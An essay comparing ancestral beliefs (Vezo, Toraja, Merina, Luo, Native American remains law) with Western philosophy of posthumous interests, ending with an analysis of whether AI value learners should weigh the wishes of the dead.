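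Many of the older children who imagined life after death were not imagining ancestors. The Vezo also tell stories about people who die, climb out of their graves and roam the forest in search of food, stinking and dressed in white. Astuti asked a nine-year-old girl whether the dead receive the rum and rice that families offer them. The girl said no, they just wander about looking for leftover rice. After the tomb story, children but not adults were more likely to say that parts of the dead man's body still worked, and Astuti thinks they were picturing one of these risen corpses. A child's answer that something still works after death is therefore weaker evidence of a belief in ancestors than the same answer from an adult.

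### Why the story changed the answers

Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo have two conceptions of death, one learned from watching animals and people die and the other from taking part in ritual. A story about a hospital brings the first to mind, and a story about a tomb brings the second. The women who washed the dead woman in cold water were relying on what they had learned from watching death. Just before the men closed her coffin, an old woman made the dead woman's two small children look at their mother's face and told them never to call her name again. The old woman was relying on the conception learned from ritual, since people feared that the mother's spirit might come looking for the children.

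People are easily moved from one to the other. The head of Astuti's adoptive family used to end his whispered speeches to the dead by announcing loudly that it was over and there would be no reply. Everyone would laugh and get up to finish the rum.

But each person heard only one story, so the experiment alone cannot show that anyone holds both conceptions. Astuti decided against a second interview because she thought it would be hard to justify asking respected elders the same odd questions again. She matched the two groups of adults by age, sex, education and churchgoing, but could not rule out some other difference between them. Her knowledge of the village provides some of the missing evidence. In *Ancestors and the Afterlife*, she reports that some of the people who insisted that Rampy was rotting underground, with his head full of worms, had themselves offered rice after dreaming of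 a dead relative or paid for repairs to the family tomb.

The story may also have changed whom people took the questions to be about. One 19-year-old woman explained that the dead man's corpse could not hear, but that his wandering spirit could. If most people thought of the corpse after one story and the spirit after the other, they could have given different answers without changing their minds. The last three questions partly avoid this problem because they were specifically about whether the man's body, his mind and his spirit still worked. After the corpse story, people said on average that 2.3 of the three had stopped working, compared with 2.0 after the tomb story. The difference was only just statistically significant, so confusion about whom the questions meant may well explain part of the main result.

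Another explanation is that people are committed to the ancestors in some way other than believing facts about them. Maurice Bloch noticed that nineteenth-century missionaries in the Malagasy highlands attacked sacred objects but left people's relations with the ancestors alone. Because missionaries were experts at spotting rival beliefs, Bloch inferred that the ancestors were not an object of belief in the Christian sense. He also describes ritual as a kind of deference, in which people do things as someone did them long ago and stop asking how they work.

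The Vezo offerings are a good example of deference. Some people told Astuti that the dead inhale the flavour of the food, and that this is why meat from a sacrificed cow tastes of nothing. Others wondered how a spirit could eat without a mouth, and suggested that the dead only care about being remembered. The most sceptical said that lighting tobacco for a dead man makes no sense, and that people do it because it has always been the Malagasy way. They could all take part in the same offering, much as a Confucian could sacrifice "as if" the dead were present.

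But deference alone does not explain why a few sentences about a tomb led people to say that a stranger remembered where he lived. For Astuti, using an idea to work out something new is evidence of believing it, and the story had not mentioned Rapeto's memory. Her test is not decisive, since readers can work out things about a character in a novel without believing he exists. People's behaviour outside the interview is harder to explain this way. Parents who avoid talking about ancestors in front of their children, for fear of a visit, seem to think the visit could really happen.

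Astuti and Harris also suggested making people answer very quickly. If the ancestral view takes more thought, people in a hurry should fall back on the view that death ends everything. They rather expected this result but had not yet run the test.

Astuti expected many anthropologists to blame the questions, since a villager's yes or no about a made-up stranger may mean very little to him. She replied that the questions stayed the same while the answers changed with the story. This is a good reply to the claim that the format produced all the denials, but both stories are leading. One ends with a death in hospital, and the other mentions dreams, in which the Vezo believe the dead visit them. Without a neutral version, it is impossible to know how people would have answered unprompted.

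Astuti and Harris found no consistent effect of question order, which seems to weaken one form of this objection. If questions about heartbeats and healing had made people think of a corpse and so deny that the man could remember anything, those who answered these questions first should have been more sceptical about the mind than those who answered them last.

Astuti concludes that researchers studying the belief in ancestors should ask "when and where it is deployed", instead of whether people hold it. She thinks the idea that the dead go on thinking and feeling is fragile, because a joke can dispel it, but no less compelling while it lasts. Her account probably explains more of the evidence than either deference or the wording of the questions, but it may make people's views sound tidier than they are. In her later work, Astuti stresses that most adults had only tentative ideas about how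 the dead live, and that some soon gave up trying to explain, telling her "I don't know, I have never been dead."

### A similar experiment in Vanuatu

Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Body Survive Death?*, used the same method with 228 people. Half lived in Austin, Texas, and half on Tanna, an island in the Pacific nation of Vanuatu. Much of Tanna converted to Presbyterianism between 1910 and 1930, but many villages have kept *kastom*, the rules for life that people trace to their ancestors. At each site, 57 people heard a story about death with religious cues, and the other 57 heard one about medical treatment.

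The Texans said that more mental than bodily functions continued, whichever story they had heard. On Tanna, people who heard the religious story said that more bodily than mental functions continued. Vezo adults tend to expect the mind to outlast the body, but not all people who honour ancestors do. The result on Tanna may have more to do with the church than with *kastom*. Many Christians there read the Bible literally, and Watson-Jones and colleagues had predicted that belief in the resurrection would lead them to say that the body continues too.

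People on Tanna also explained death biologically. In *The coexistence of natural and supernatural explanations within and across domains*, Busch, Watson-Jones and Legare (2016) studied 72 islanders in three age groups and found that biological explanations were among the most common in each.

### Whether the dead want anything now

Astuti and Harris say that, on the ancestral view, the dead can still want things. None of their fourteen questions was about wanting, so this part of their interpretation comes from Astuti's years in the village. The closest questions were whether the dead man felt hungry and whether he missed his children. Adults mostly said no to the group of questions that included hunger, and said yes slightly more often than no to the group that included missing his children. But the second group also included questions about his wife's name and his house, which he could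 remember without wanting anything.

The tomb story was also a poor way to find out what people think the dead want, because Rapeto had nothing to complain about. His cross was finished and his family was happy. A story about a man whose sons had let his tomb fall down might have produced quite different answers, especially if Astuti had asked whether he wanted them to repair it. Astuti suspected that people would have said yes more often about their own recently dead husband or daughter.

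The experiments show that some adults think a dead man still has a mental life, at least when they have a tomb in mind, and that many others deny it. They do not show how many think he wants anything. What people said when someone fell ill or a tomb needed work is better evidence on that question. They told Astuti that one dead woman was angry because her children had not yet given her a cement cross, or that another was cold.

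Astuti asked a very old man in Betania whether animals have spirits too. He was the head of his family and dreamed of his dead forebears almost every night. Younger people had dismissed the idea as absurd, since nobody ever dreams of a dead animal. He thought about it and said that whales and dolphins might have spirits, but that a dead dolphin would have no reason to visit a human being and would go to its own children instead, because it would miss them.

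## How ancestral standing differs from a posthumous interest

The old man in Betania thought that even a dead dolphin would miss its children. Western philosophers who write about posthumous interests assume that nobody misses anything after death. Heathwood makes this explicit by supposing that there is no afterlife and that a person does not even go on existing as a corpse.

People who put out food for a dead mother treat her as someone who is there and may be hungry. When a Merina ancestor complains of the cold, his interest in a new shroud is likewise an ordinary interest that he has now. It is not what philosophers call a posthumous interest, because he did not have it while he was alive. Zed's interest in being cremated is posthumous in that sense, since he asked for cremation before he died and, unlike the ancestor, makes no new requests.

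The table compares the four cases and the Western account on the five questions from the opening section.

| | What the dead need | Why the living provide it | Who speaks for the dead | How they lose their standing | Who never has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbiti's living-dead | Food, drink, remembrance | Fellowship with them | Relatives who dream of them | The last person who knew them dies | People nobody remembers |
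| Chinese ancestors | Food, money, a dry grave, an heir | Descent, inheritance, fear after misfortune | Mediums, oracles, the lineage | The family dies out or removes the tablet | Unmarried daughters, unless the family finds them a husband |
| Merina ancestors | Shrouds, company | Fear, duty, affection | Relatives who dream of them | Relatives merge the bones and forget the names | People cut off from tomb and land, as slaves were |
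| Toraja "sick persons" | Food, company, a funeral | Honour, debts, love | Children, siblings, village elders | The funeral turns them into the dead, and later into ancestors | Commoners, who have one night |
| Western posthumous interests | Whatever they wanted in life | Duty or respect | Wills, executors, friends | No agreed end, though courts set limits | On the desire account, people who formed no wishes |

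Nobody in the last row provides anything out of fear, because the dead of Western philosophy can do nothing if the living refuse.

### Where the models give different answers

The Kenyan grandmother who died in 1950 wanted her family to keep her field. Suppose that in 1960 her son dreams that she asks for a goat. If she is still present, the dream may be a message from her, and a careful son might ask a diviner what she wants now, as the groom in Bao'an consulted a second god. On the Western account, she no longer wants anything, so the dream can at most remind him of something she used to say. If she never mentioned goats, the dream is evidence only of what is on his own mind.

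The dead may also need things they never wanted in life. According to *Exchanging with the Dead*, Ibaloy families give a dead person money to hand out to the other dead, and the soul of a pig to raise. An Ibaloy woman who knows the custom might want these things while she is alive. But the girl in Bao'an who died in her first year could not have wanted the husband she asked for decades later, so that interest cannot be derived from her life by any theory based on desires.

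The view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them might do better, since a place in a family could be one of those things. Heathwood mentions two difficulties for such views. Peter Railton argued that nothing can be good for someone unless she would find it at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and well informed, and it is hard to know how to apply that test to a baby. The other difficulty is saying when the harm occurs. Pitcher and Feinberg can place it in the years when the person had the desire, but a girl who never wanted a husband had no such years.

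Suppose that the grandmother's childless sister wanted a grave beside the church. In the villages Wolf studied, she would have risked becoming a ghost to everybody. On the Western account, her lack of children doesn't affect her interest in the grave. She may have nobody to arrange it or to complain on her behalf, but a stranger who digs up her bones thwarts her wish as much as a nephew would. A posthumous interest gives everyone some reason not to thwart it, while an ancestor's claim falls on particular relatives. Kinship can determine even small details of a burial. An Ibaloy man whose forebear was buried in a *shindi*, the blanket of rich families, must be buried in one too, whatever he would have chosen.

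By the end of 2026 everyone who knew the grandmother has died. This ends her standing under Mbiti's rule, but it would not end it among the Suku. Her posthumous interest in the field also continues, but it cannot guide anyone once nobody knows she had it and no evidence of it remains.

Suppose that in 1970 she had appeared to her son in a dream again and told him to sell the field to pay for a grandchild's operation. If she can still change her mind, the dream works like a new will, and her old wish lapses. Asker's rule about changing desires would give the same result. So a philosopher and a Suku elder could accept the same rule and still reach different conclusions about the field, because they disagree about whether the grandmother can still change her mind.

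This suggests that the models differ largely over what exists and rather little over morality. A philosopher who became convinced that the grandmother was in the room would presumably take her request for a goat seriously, and the sale of the field too. But he would still have no reason to think that her standing depended on having had children, or that only her relatives owed her anything, so that part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that the dead survive.

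### A burial dispute in Kenya

S. M. Otieno, a prominent Luo lawyer in Nairobi, died in December 1986. He left no will, according to the Kenya Law Reform Commission's *Concept Paper on Need for Disposal of Dead Body Legislation in Kenya*. His widow, Wambui, began arranging to bury him at Upper Matasia in Ngong, but his clan, the Umira Kager, wanted him buried at Nyalgunga, his ancestral home. Nation's *When Wambui Otieno took the Umira Kager clan by the horns* describes the clan's argument that it "owns" the body, whatever Otieno may have wished.

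Otieno's brother, Joash Ochieng Ougo, testified that if the family did not bury Otieno at Nyalgunga, his spirit would follow them all. Ougo also expected that his clansmen would spit on him. When the widow's lawyer asked whether he could explain to the spirits that it was not his fault, he said no, because nobody can catch such spirits or talk to them. Ougo evidently feared both his clansmen and the spirits, but on his account Otieno had to be buried at Nyalgunga because of his place in the family, and nobody needed to show that he had asked for this before or after his death.

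The clan won, but the appeal judges remarked that "it is not sufficient to write wills" and suggested that parliament might legislate on burials, including the wishes of the dead. Deche (2025) points out in *Burial Rights and Rites* that parliament still has not done so. She describes the customary approach to death as based on the group and the statutory approach as based on individual rights. About 90 per cent of Kenyan burial cases concern a man's body, and most of them set his widow against another family member.

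Deche would let the man's own choices in life decide how he is buried. If he married in church, Christian rules should govern his burial too, and his widow should not have to give way to custom. This resembles the way philosophers infer a posthumous interest from the life someone led. A church wedding is rather rough evidence of a man's burial wishes, since he may marry in church and still want to be buried beside his grandfather.

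Kenyan judges use both models. In *SAN v GW* (2020), Kenya's Court of Appeal noted earlier rulings that customary law governs burial disputes. In *Kudha & 2 others v Adhola & another* (2025), the same court named three factors that often dominate such disputes: the dead person's wishes, the duty of those who were closest to him, and the customs of his community. The list includes no rule for weighing his wishes against custom when they call for different graves.

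### Aristotle, mourners and doubters

The contrast is less clear than it looks in these cases. In Aristotle's account, a dead man's good depended on how his descendants fared, so it went on changing after his death. Aristotle found it odd that a dead man should be happy at one time and wretched at another, but also odd that his descendants' fortunes should not affect him at all. As Heathwood notes, he concluded that events after death matter much less to people than similar events during their lives. Aristotle's dead man also makes no requests, and his family can find out how he is doing only by looking at how his children are doing.

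Many Westerners, like the Swedes who sense their dead, also behave as though the dead were present. In *Longtermism and its Limits*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Jordan Walters points to the questions families ask after a death, such as what the dead person should wear and what to put on the tombstone. He thinks these questions show respect for the dead themselves, beyond any concern for the living. He imagines a pill that would remove all grief and remembrance, so that people could spend their time and money, including the $7,000 to $12,000 an American funeral costs, on future generations instead. Walters expects most people to refuse the pill, and suggests that one reason is that taking it would disrespect the dead.

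A widow may have other reasons to refuse it, such as not wanting to lose her own attachment to her husband. Walters admits he is mainly testing intuitions. Still, choosing a suit for a corpse is not very different from laying out a Toraja *to makula'* fully dressed.

The difference is easier to see when the dead reply. A widow in Ohio may tell her husband about her day and feel that he answers. If she said he now wanted his brother to return the car, the brother would probably be kind to her but keep it. The Ibaloy family took their dead grandfather's request seriously enough to note his shoe size.

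Some practitioners doubt that the dead are still active, which also narrows the gap between ancestral standing and a posthumous interest. Vezo adults mostly said that a dead man's mind and body had stopped working, and Xunzi's gentleman sacrificed without expecting anyone to come. On this point they are close to Heathwood. But a sceptical Vezo man whose sister dreams that their mother is cold may still pay his share of the concrete. Whatever he thinks about spirits, the dream gives him a reason to act, at least for his sister's sake. Comparing what people accept as evidence that they owe something to the dead is therefore safer than comparing their beliefs about where the dead are.

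### Kennewick Man and the law on Native American remains

Heathwood lists disturbing remains for archaeology among the acts that might wrongfully harm the dead. In the United States, the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act of 1990 (NAGPRA) allows descendants, tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations to reclaim such remains from museums and federal agencies. The Act combines elements of both models, and a dispute over one skeleton showed how incompatible they can be.

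In July 1996 two young men found a skull in the Columbia River at Kennewick, Washington. It belonged to a nearly complete skeleton more than 8,000 years old. The press called him Kennewick Man, and tribes in the region called him the Ancient One. Four tribal groups asked for his immediate burial, explaining that when remains stay above the ground, "their spirits are at unrest". Their claim was about the man's condition in 1996 and did not depend on what he had wanted in life. Eight scientists sued for the chance to study him.

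Nobody knew much about his wishes. Government experts found that he had lived for about thirty years with a stone point in his hip and had died at 45 to 50, but there was very little evidence of how people in the region buried their dead in his time. A philosopher who wanted to respect his posthumous interests would have had to guess at them, perhaps by assuming that most people would not want strangers to measure their skulls.

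A federal appeals court sided with the scientists in *Bonnichsen v. United States*. Judge Gould (2004) stressed that the Act covers remains connected with a tribe, people or culture "that is indigenous" to the country, and he read the present tense to require a significant relationship between the dead person and a group that exists now. The government had wanted to include anyone who lived in the country before Europeans arrived, and its lawyers conceded that this would cover Adam and Eve if their bones were found in the United States. A government expert argued that the tribes' oral traditions, some of which may refer to ancient floods and eruptions, showed that they had lived there for a very long time. Gould thought such stories changed too much, and mixed history too freely with myth, to establish a connection across more than eight thousand years.

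Gould found that the Act, as it applies to newly discovered remains, mainly aims to respect the burial traditions of living American Indians and to protect the dignity of the human body after death. The first aim is for the sake of the living, and the second could be for the sake of the dead man, but then it is strange that he should lose the Act's protection because he has no known relatives. The ruling makes more sense on the ancestral model, in which the dead have claims only on their own people.

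Much of the argument was therefore about kinship. Joseph Siofele told the court that the skeleton was Polynesian and that he was its descendant. The Ethnic Minority Council of America objected that the real descendants might not belong to the claimant tribes or share their religious views. This objection was fair, and the dead man may not have shared those views either.

In June 2015 the geneticist Eske Willerslev and colleagues published Kennewick Man's genome in *The ancestry and affiliations of Kennewick Man*. He was closer to modern Native Americans than to any other population. Several groups, including the Colville, one of five claimant tribes, seemed to descend from a population closely related to his. According to the Burke Museum's *The Ancient One, Kennewick Man* (2017), Congress then provided for his return in a separate Act, which superseded the NAGPRA process. In February 2017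 more than 200 members of five tribes and bands gathered to bury him, the Associated Press reported in *Tribes lay remains of Kennewick Man to rest* (2017). At a celebration covered by ICT, a speaker thanked the politicians who had helped in "bringing our ancestor home". The genome had strengthened the tribes' right to speak for him, but it couldn't show what he would have wanted.

The current rules took effect in January 2024 and are closer to the ancestral model than the earlier ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (2023), a "reasonable connection" between the remains and a tribe is enough, without proof of continuity through time. Without other information, a museum may rely on the place the bones came from. It must defer to traditional knowledge, which now counts as expert opinion, and get the consent of descendants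 or tribes before it allows any research. The tribes might still have lost their 2004 case under these rules, because Gould ruled on the earlier question of whether the man was Native American at all, and he held that location could not settle it.

The dead person's own wishes hardly appear in the regulations. A museum may keep human remains that it acquired with the full knowledge and consent of the next of kin or, if none can be identified, of the tribe's governing body. This rule does not mention the dead person's consent. Read literally, it would require the relatives' consent even if a woman had left her skeleton to a university.

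Some of the dead have nobody to claim them. The Interior Department has abolished the category of "culturally unidentifiable" remains, but a museum may still conclude that it cannot connect a skeleton with any tribe. According to National Park Service guidance, if there is no known descendant either, the museum can choose whether to hand over or rebury the bones. It must look after them in the meantime, so these dead keep some protection that does not depend on kinship. Tribes do not have to ask for remains, but they lose the right to ask once someone else has reburied the remains.

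Pratt and Kalandadze (2024), in *Department of Interior Revises Regulations for Native American Graves Protection*, note that museums and federal agencies have five years to update their inventories. In June 2026 Senator Brian Schatz pressed fifteen museums and universities to return remains promptly, according to Maui Now's *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains* (2026). Gookin (2026), in *Wyoming archaeologists take BLM to court over Native sites, human remains*, covers a lawsuit against the federal Bureau of Land Management over six sites, in which archaeologists argue that officials have stretched the Act far beyond what Congress intended. The dispute is partly over whether animal remains count as funerary objects, according to The College Fix's *Wyoming archeologists claim federal regs are destroying Native American research*. The regulations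 rely on the traditional knowledge of descendants and tribes to identify such objects, so the living have a large say in what belongs to the dead.

### Restating an ancestor's claim

Someone who doubts that the dead exist may still want to honour ancestral claims. They can restate the claims as wishes people had while alive, and this works well for many of the dead. A Merina mother who helped to wrap her own parents probably wanted her children to wrap her, and they can fulfil that wish even if she no longer exists. She may also have wanted them to keep up the whole custom, including its attention to dreams, which would give even a demand she could not have foreseen some basis in her life. If her daughter dreams that her mother is cold and buys her a shroud, the daughter is then doing what her mother wanted.

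However, the mother presumably also wanted to be warm, and a shroud cannot warm someone who does not exist. The restated interest therefore includes having the shroud but leaves out the warmth it was meant to provide.

An ancestral claim can't always be explained by the wishes a person had while alive. Some of the dead, like the girl in Bao'an, had no such wishes. A bundle of "combined great ancestors" receives a single shroud, but no single person in it had wishes that could explain the gift. In other cases, the person's wishes conflict with the claim. If a Luo man wanted a grave near his wife and his clan demands that he be buried at home, his wishes count against the ancestral claim.

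Some ancestral claims therefore lose something when they are treated as posthumous interests, and the largest loss is probably the relationship between the living and the dead. Suku elders scold a dead man for neglecting his family, and so expect him to have duties of his own. Mourners on Luang-Sermata asked their dead for permission to leave the village, and so expected the dead to be able to release them from obligations. Zed's daughter cannot expect Zed to have duties or to release her from any.

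## Whether a value learner should count the dead

A Toraja woman brings a bowl of rice to the bed where her father has lain since he died eight months ago. An AI system that helps run the household sees this every day. As a value learner, it has to work out from such evidence what it should help bring about. It would order the same rice whether her father wants it, she wants to mourn him, or custom requires somebody to feed him and she is the eldest.

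### What her conduct can show

Suppose the system starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third, and each explanation implies a 95 per cent chance that she will bring the rice on any given day. After a hundred days of rice, the probabilities are still one third each, and another ten years of watching would not change them.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest version of the method, in which the system infers a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) from human behaviour and then acts to maximise the score. A reader objected that many different goals fit the same actions. The post's author agreed, and added that the system also needs to know which actions are mistakes if it is to do better for people than they would do for themselves. In the Toraja house, the way the daughter carries the bowl is consistent with two goals. If the system treats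 her belief that her father is hungry as a mistake, it will conclude that she really wants to mourn him. Otherwise it may conclude that she wants him fed.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out a formula that researchers often use to infer preferences from choices:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably she takes the better option. If bringing the rice is worth 2 more to the daughter than not bringing it, and β is 1, she will bring it about 88 per cent of the time. But the 2 could stand for her father's comfort, her own comfort or her reputation with the neighbours, and the formula gives the same prediction in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot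 rule out the absurd hypothesis that people always choose what they least want.

The system would learn more if something in the house changed.

| What changes | If she thinks he wants rice | If she wants to mourn him | If she is following custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would know if she stopped | She continues | She continues | She may stop |
| A helper offers to bring the rice | She can accept | She would rather do it herself | She accepts if custom allows a helper |
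| The elders drop the custom | She continues | She continues, perhaps in another way | She stops |
| She learns that he had asked for no food | She stops | She may continue | She continues |

The most useful test is probably whether a helper could do the act instead. A helper can bring rice to a hungry man but cannot mourn in the daughter's place. Confucius similarly felt that if he did not attend a sacrifice, it was as if he had not sacrificed. Still, most people have several motives at once, and a daughter who has followed a custom all her life may keep to it even when she is alone.

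A value learner could ask a person how she regards the dead. It would have to ask more than once and in different settings, since Vezo villagers gave different answers about a dead man depending on the story they had just heard.

Even perfect evidence about the daughter could show only that she feeds her dead father for his sake, not that he wants anything. Mozi's host may sincerely hope that his guests enjoy their dinner even if no guests are coming. To decide whether the father has interests, the system's designers need a view about the dead as well as a theory of the daughter's motives.

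Research on AI alignment has mostly ignored this question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most use preferences as a substitute for values, which they never define. A record of the daughter's preferences would show that she chose to bring the rice, but not for whose sake she chose it.

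### Counting only the living

The simplest policy is to count only living people, along with whatever they want for the dead. A well-known proposal of this kind relies on extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more and thought longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should not just hand him box A, because he would ask for box B if he knew.

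Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. He would start with the billions of people alive today and include anyone else, such as chimpanzees, only if those people's extrapolated wishes were to include them.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, applies this to the dead, using the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964. If a large majority of living people would decide on reflection that it was fair to include Szilard, the system could include him. If the designers mistakenly included him from the start, the mistake might be hard to undo. So the best argument for starting with the living is that it leaves the question to people who know more than the designers do. Starting with the living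 need not be unkind to the dead, because many living people care about how the dead are treated and want, for example, their parents' graves left alone.

Arbital gives a political reason too. "The people who are still alive" is an easy boundary to agree on, and it includes everyone who could oppose the project. Arbital notes that Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". This might not reassure an Ibaloy family who believes that their dead grandfather rebuked them and asked for shoes. Where people believe that the dead can object, living relatives will object on their behalf. Arbital itself mentions offended relatives as a reason to include infants and people frozen in the hope of revival, and the same reason applies to a dead Merina grandmother.

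A reader commenting on the same page doubts that the boundary is so obvious. The reader suggests that someone old-fashioned might want equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and that a rich person might want weight in proportion to influence. Neither view is obviously less reasonable than giving a vote to everyone alive when the system starts.

Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. By "the past" he meant people alive now, who might want to inspect the future their AI would create before letting it begin. He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

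This is a good argument against obeying the opinions people held in 1800, but a weaker one against counting their extrapolated wishes. If a method can correct the prejudices of someone alive today, in principle it could correct those of someone who died in 1830. The practical obstacle is that Yudkowsky wanted a detailed model of each individual mind, and for nearly all of the dead there is too little information to make one.

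### Counting what the dead wanted while alive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whose wishes such an AI should extrapolate and listed the dead among the doubtful cases. Anyone who thinks Zed's family harmed him by burying him has a reason to include them.

Suppose the Toraja father tells the system that he wants a large funeral, and it gives this wish full weight. He dies the next day. His relatives may still care about the wish, but if the system counts only the living, it stops giving the wish any weight of its own just when the funeral can be held.

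Most people would dislike being treated this way, which leads to an argument from reciprocity. People who want later generations to respect their wishes should respect the wishes of those who came before. Partridge made a similar argument, though he did not believe that the dead have interests.

Reciprocity therefore supports honouring the dead, but it does not show that the dead have interests. A system that counted only the living could honour the dead because the living want it to. The argument also applies mainly to the recent dead. Ignoring a farmer who died in 1400, and of whom no record survives, would hardly make anyone worry about their own will. Honouring the dead also would not guarantee that later generations honoured the people who did so, since those generations could decide for themselves.

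A related argument compares the dead to a person's earlier self. Suppose a woman promises herself at twenty that she will keep speaking her grandmother's language, and at fifty she finds it a chore. Like the dead, her younger self can't be consulted. But if she drops every commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient, she can hardly expect the plans she makes at fifty to survive until seventy. The comparison is limited, because she remembers why she made the promise and can judge whether the reason still holds, while a system deciding about a dead stranger usually knows only what the stranger promised.

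### Treating ancestors as members of the family

If a family counts its ancestors as members, a system that works for the family could do the same. When the Ibaloy grandfather asks for shoes, his relatives take the wish to be his, so a system that records it as their preference has misunderstood what it was supposed to learn. Smart and colleagues borrow a distinction from anthropology between thin descriptions of values and thick ones, which include people's purposes and social setting. A thick description of the request would include the grandfather as the person who wants the shoes.

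This approach keeps the relationship that disappears when someone restates an ancestor's claim as a posthumous interest. It also avoids having engineers who do not believe in ancestors settle the question for everyone else.

A family's rules about its dead can be unjust to the living. A system that treated the Merina taboo on marrying the descendants of slaves as the wish of respected senior members would help enforce it. Members of a family also disagree. If a Toraja son becomes a Pentecostal and refuses to kill buffaloes, while his uncles insist that the dead man needs them, the system cannot simply follow "what the community believes". It would have to take a side, probably that of whoever usually speaks for the family.

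### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than satisfy as many preferences as possible. In their account, a good assistant helps people make hard choices with better information, without assuming it knows what they value. It leaves the choice to them and respects the interests of others.

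Some roles already come with duties concerning the dead. An executor carries out a will whether or not she believes the dead have interests, and a decent undertaker treats a body properly even when no relative is in the room. An AI system that took over part of either job could take over the duties too. In the Toraja house, an assistant would order the rice and warn the daughter how much a nine-buffalo funeral would commit her to, without lecturing her about whether her father is hungry.

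This is probably the most workable policy for the AI systems that families are likely to use, because it does not require anyone to settle what happens after death. But someone still has to decide what the norms should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and where people have not reached an actual agreement, they would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to. The dead cannot negotiate, but they can be included in a hypothetical agreement about as easily as anyone else who is absent. This method still leaves open whether they should be included.

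One could partly settle the question by asking what people would agree to while they were all alive, each knowing that they would die but not when. They would presumably want others to respect modest wishes about their funerals, and they would want some limit on how long a dead owner could tie up land, as the rule against perpetuities provides. Such an agreement would protect the dead without counting them separately, but it would do little for people with no say in the norms of their own society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that many social norms are oppressive, and the old Toraja funeral rule that allowed a commoner one night and a nobleman a tower may well be one of them.

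### One funeral, added up in different ways

Suppose the father has four surviving relatives, who must choose between a small funeral and a large one. Each would gain 5 from the small one, perhaps because the family could keep its rice field. But each also cares about the father, who wanted a large funeral, and this reduces their gain from the small one by 3. The father's own stake in the large funeral is 10.

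If the system counts only the living, the small funeral scores higher by 4 × (5 − 3) = 8. If it also counts the father, with a weight of w, the difference becomes 8 − 10w, so the large funeral scores higher when w is more than 0.8.

However, the relatives' 3s come from their concern for the father, so the system may be counting him twice if it also adds his 10. Removing the 3s leaves 4 × 5 = 20 in favour of the small funeral. To reverse that result, the father's weight would have to exceed 2, twice the weight of a living person.

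| Whom the system counts | For the small funeral | For the large funeral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living, including their concern for him | 20 | 12 | Small, by 8 |
| The same, plus the father at weight 1 | 20 | 22 | Large, by 2 |
| The father at weight 1, without their concern | 20 | 10 | Small, by 10 |

If the father counts equally with everyone else, he gets his large funeral only if the system also counts his relatives' concern for him. So someone who wants the dead to count also has to say whether the system should count the concern of the people who love them.

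To avoid counting the father twice, a system can use Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' distinction between welfare preferences, which are about how someone's own life goes, and preferences that take everything into account, including other people. If the system adds up only welfare preferences, it leaves out the relatives' concern for the father but still counts his own preferences. Including their concern would give a man with four devoted children more weight than an equally decent man whom nobody liked.

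But concern for someone else can also affect a person's own welfare. A son who thinks he has shamed his father may lie awake over it for years. If 1 of each relative's 3 is such guilt, the system should still count it. The small funeral is then ahead by 4 × (5 − 1) = 16, and the father's weight must exceed 1.6. To divide the 3, the system would have to find out how the relatives would feel if they knew that the father had never wanted a large funeral, or if they never learned what he had wanted. It could not work this out just by watching them.

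The required weight also depends on the size of the family. With *n* relatives instead of four, the father's weight must exceed 0.2*n* if their concern is counted and 0.5*n* if it is excluded. A man with ten children would need a weight of more than 2 in the first case and more than 5 in the second. Every extra child therefore makes it harder for him to get the funeral he wanted, even though Toraja children contribute buffaloes to the funeral. The arithmetic is correct, since ten people who each lose 5 lose more in total than four do. But a Toraja father might reasonably feel that his children are not ten separate people whose claims compete with his.

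Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the practice of adding up preferences to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person, and the AI, follows the axioms of expected utility theory. If the AI also prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(x)

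The theorem does not determine who is on the list. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to turn out to be any of the people concerned. If the father is one of those people, he gets a weight of 1, but the argument does not show that he should be included.

An assistant that followed the norms of its role would tell the relatives what the father had said and what each funeral would cost, then let them decide, rather than adding up everyone's preferences itself. A system that treated him as still present might suggest asking him, through whatever procedure the family trusts, whether he would accept a compromise.

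### Wishes that depend on ancestors existing

Extrapolated volition corrects false beliefs, and many people would want much less for their ancestors if they learned that their ancestors no longer existed. Suppose that 6 of the father's stake of 10 came from wanting to own buffaloes in Puya and 4 from wanting people to remember him. If there is no Puya, his corrected stake is 4. If the relatives' concern stays the same, his weight must now exceed 2 instead of 0.8.

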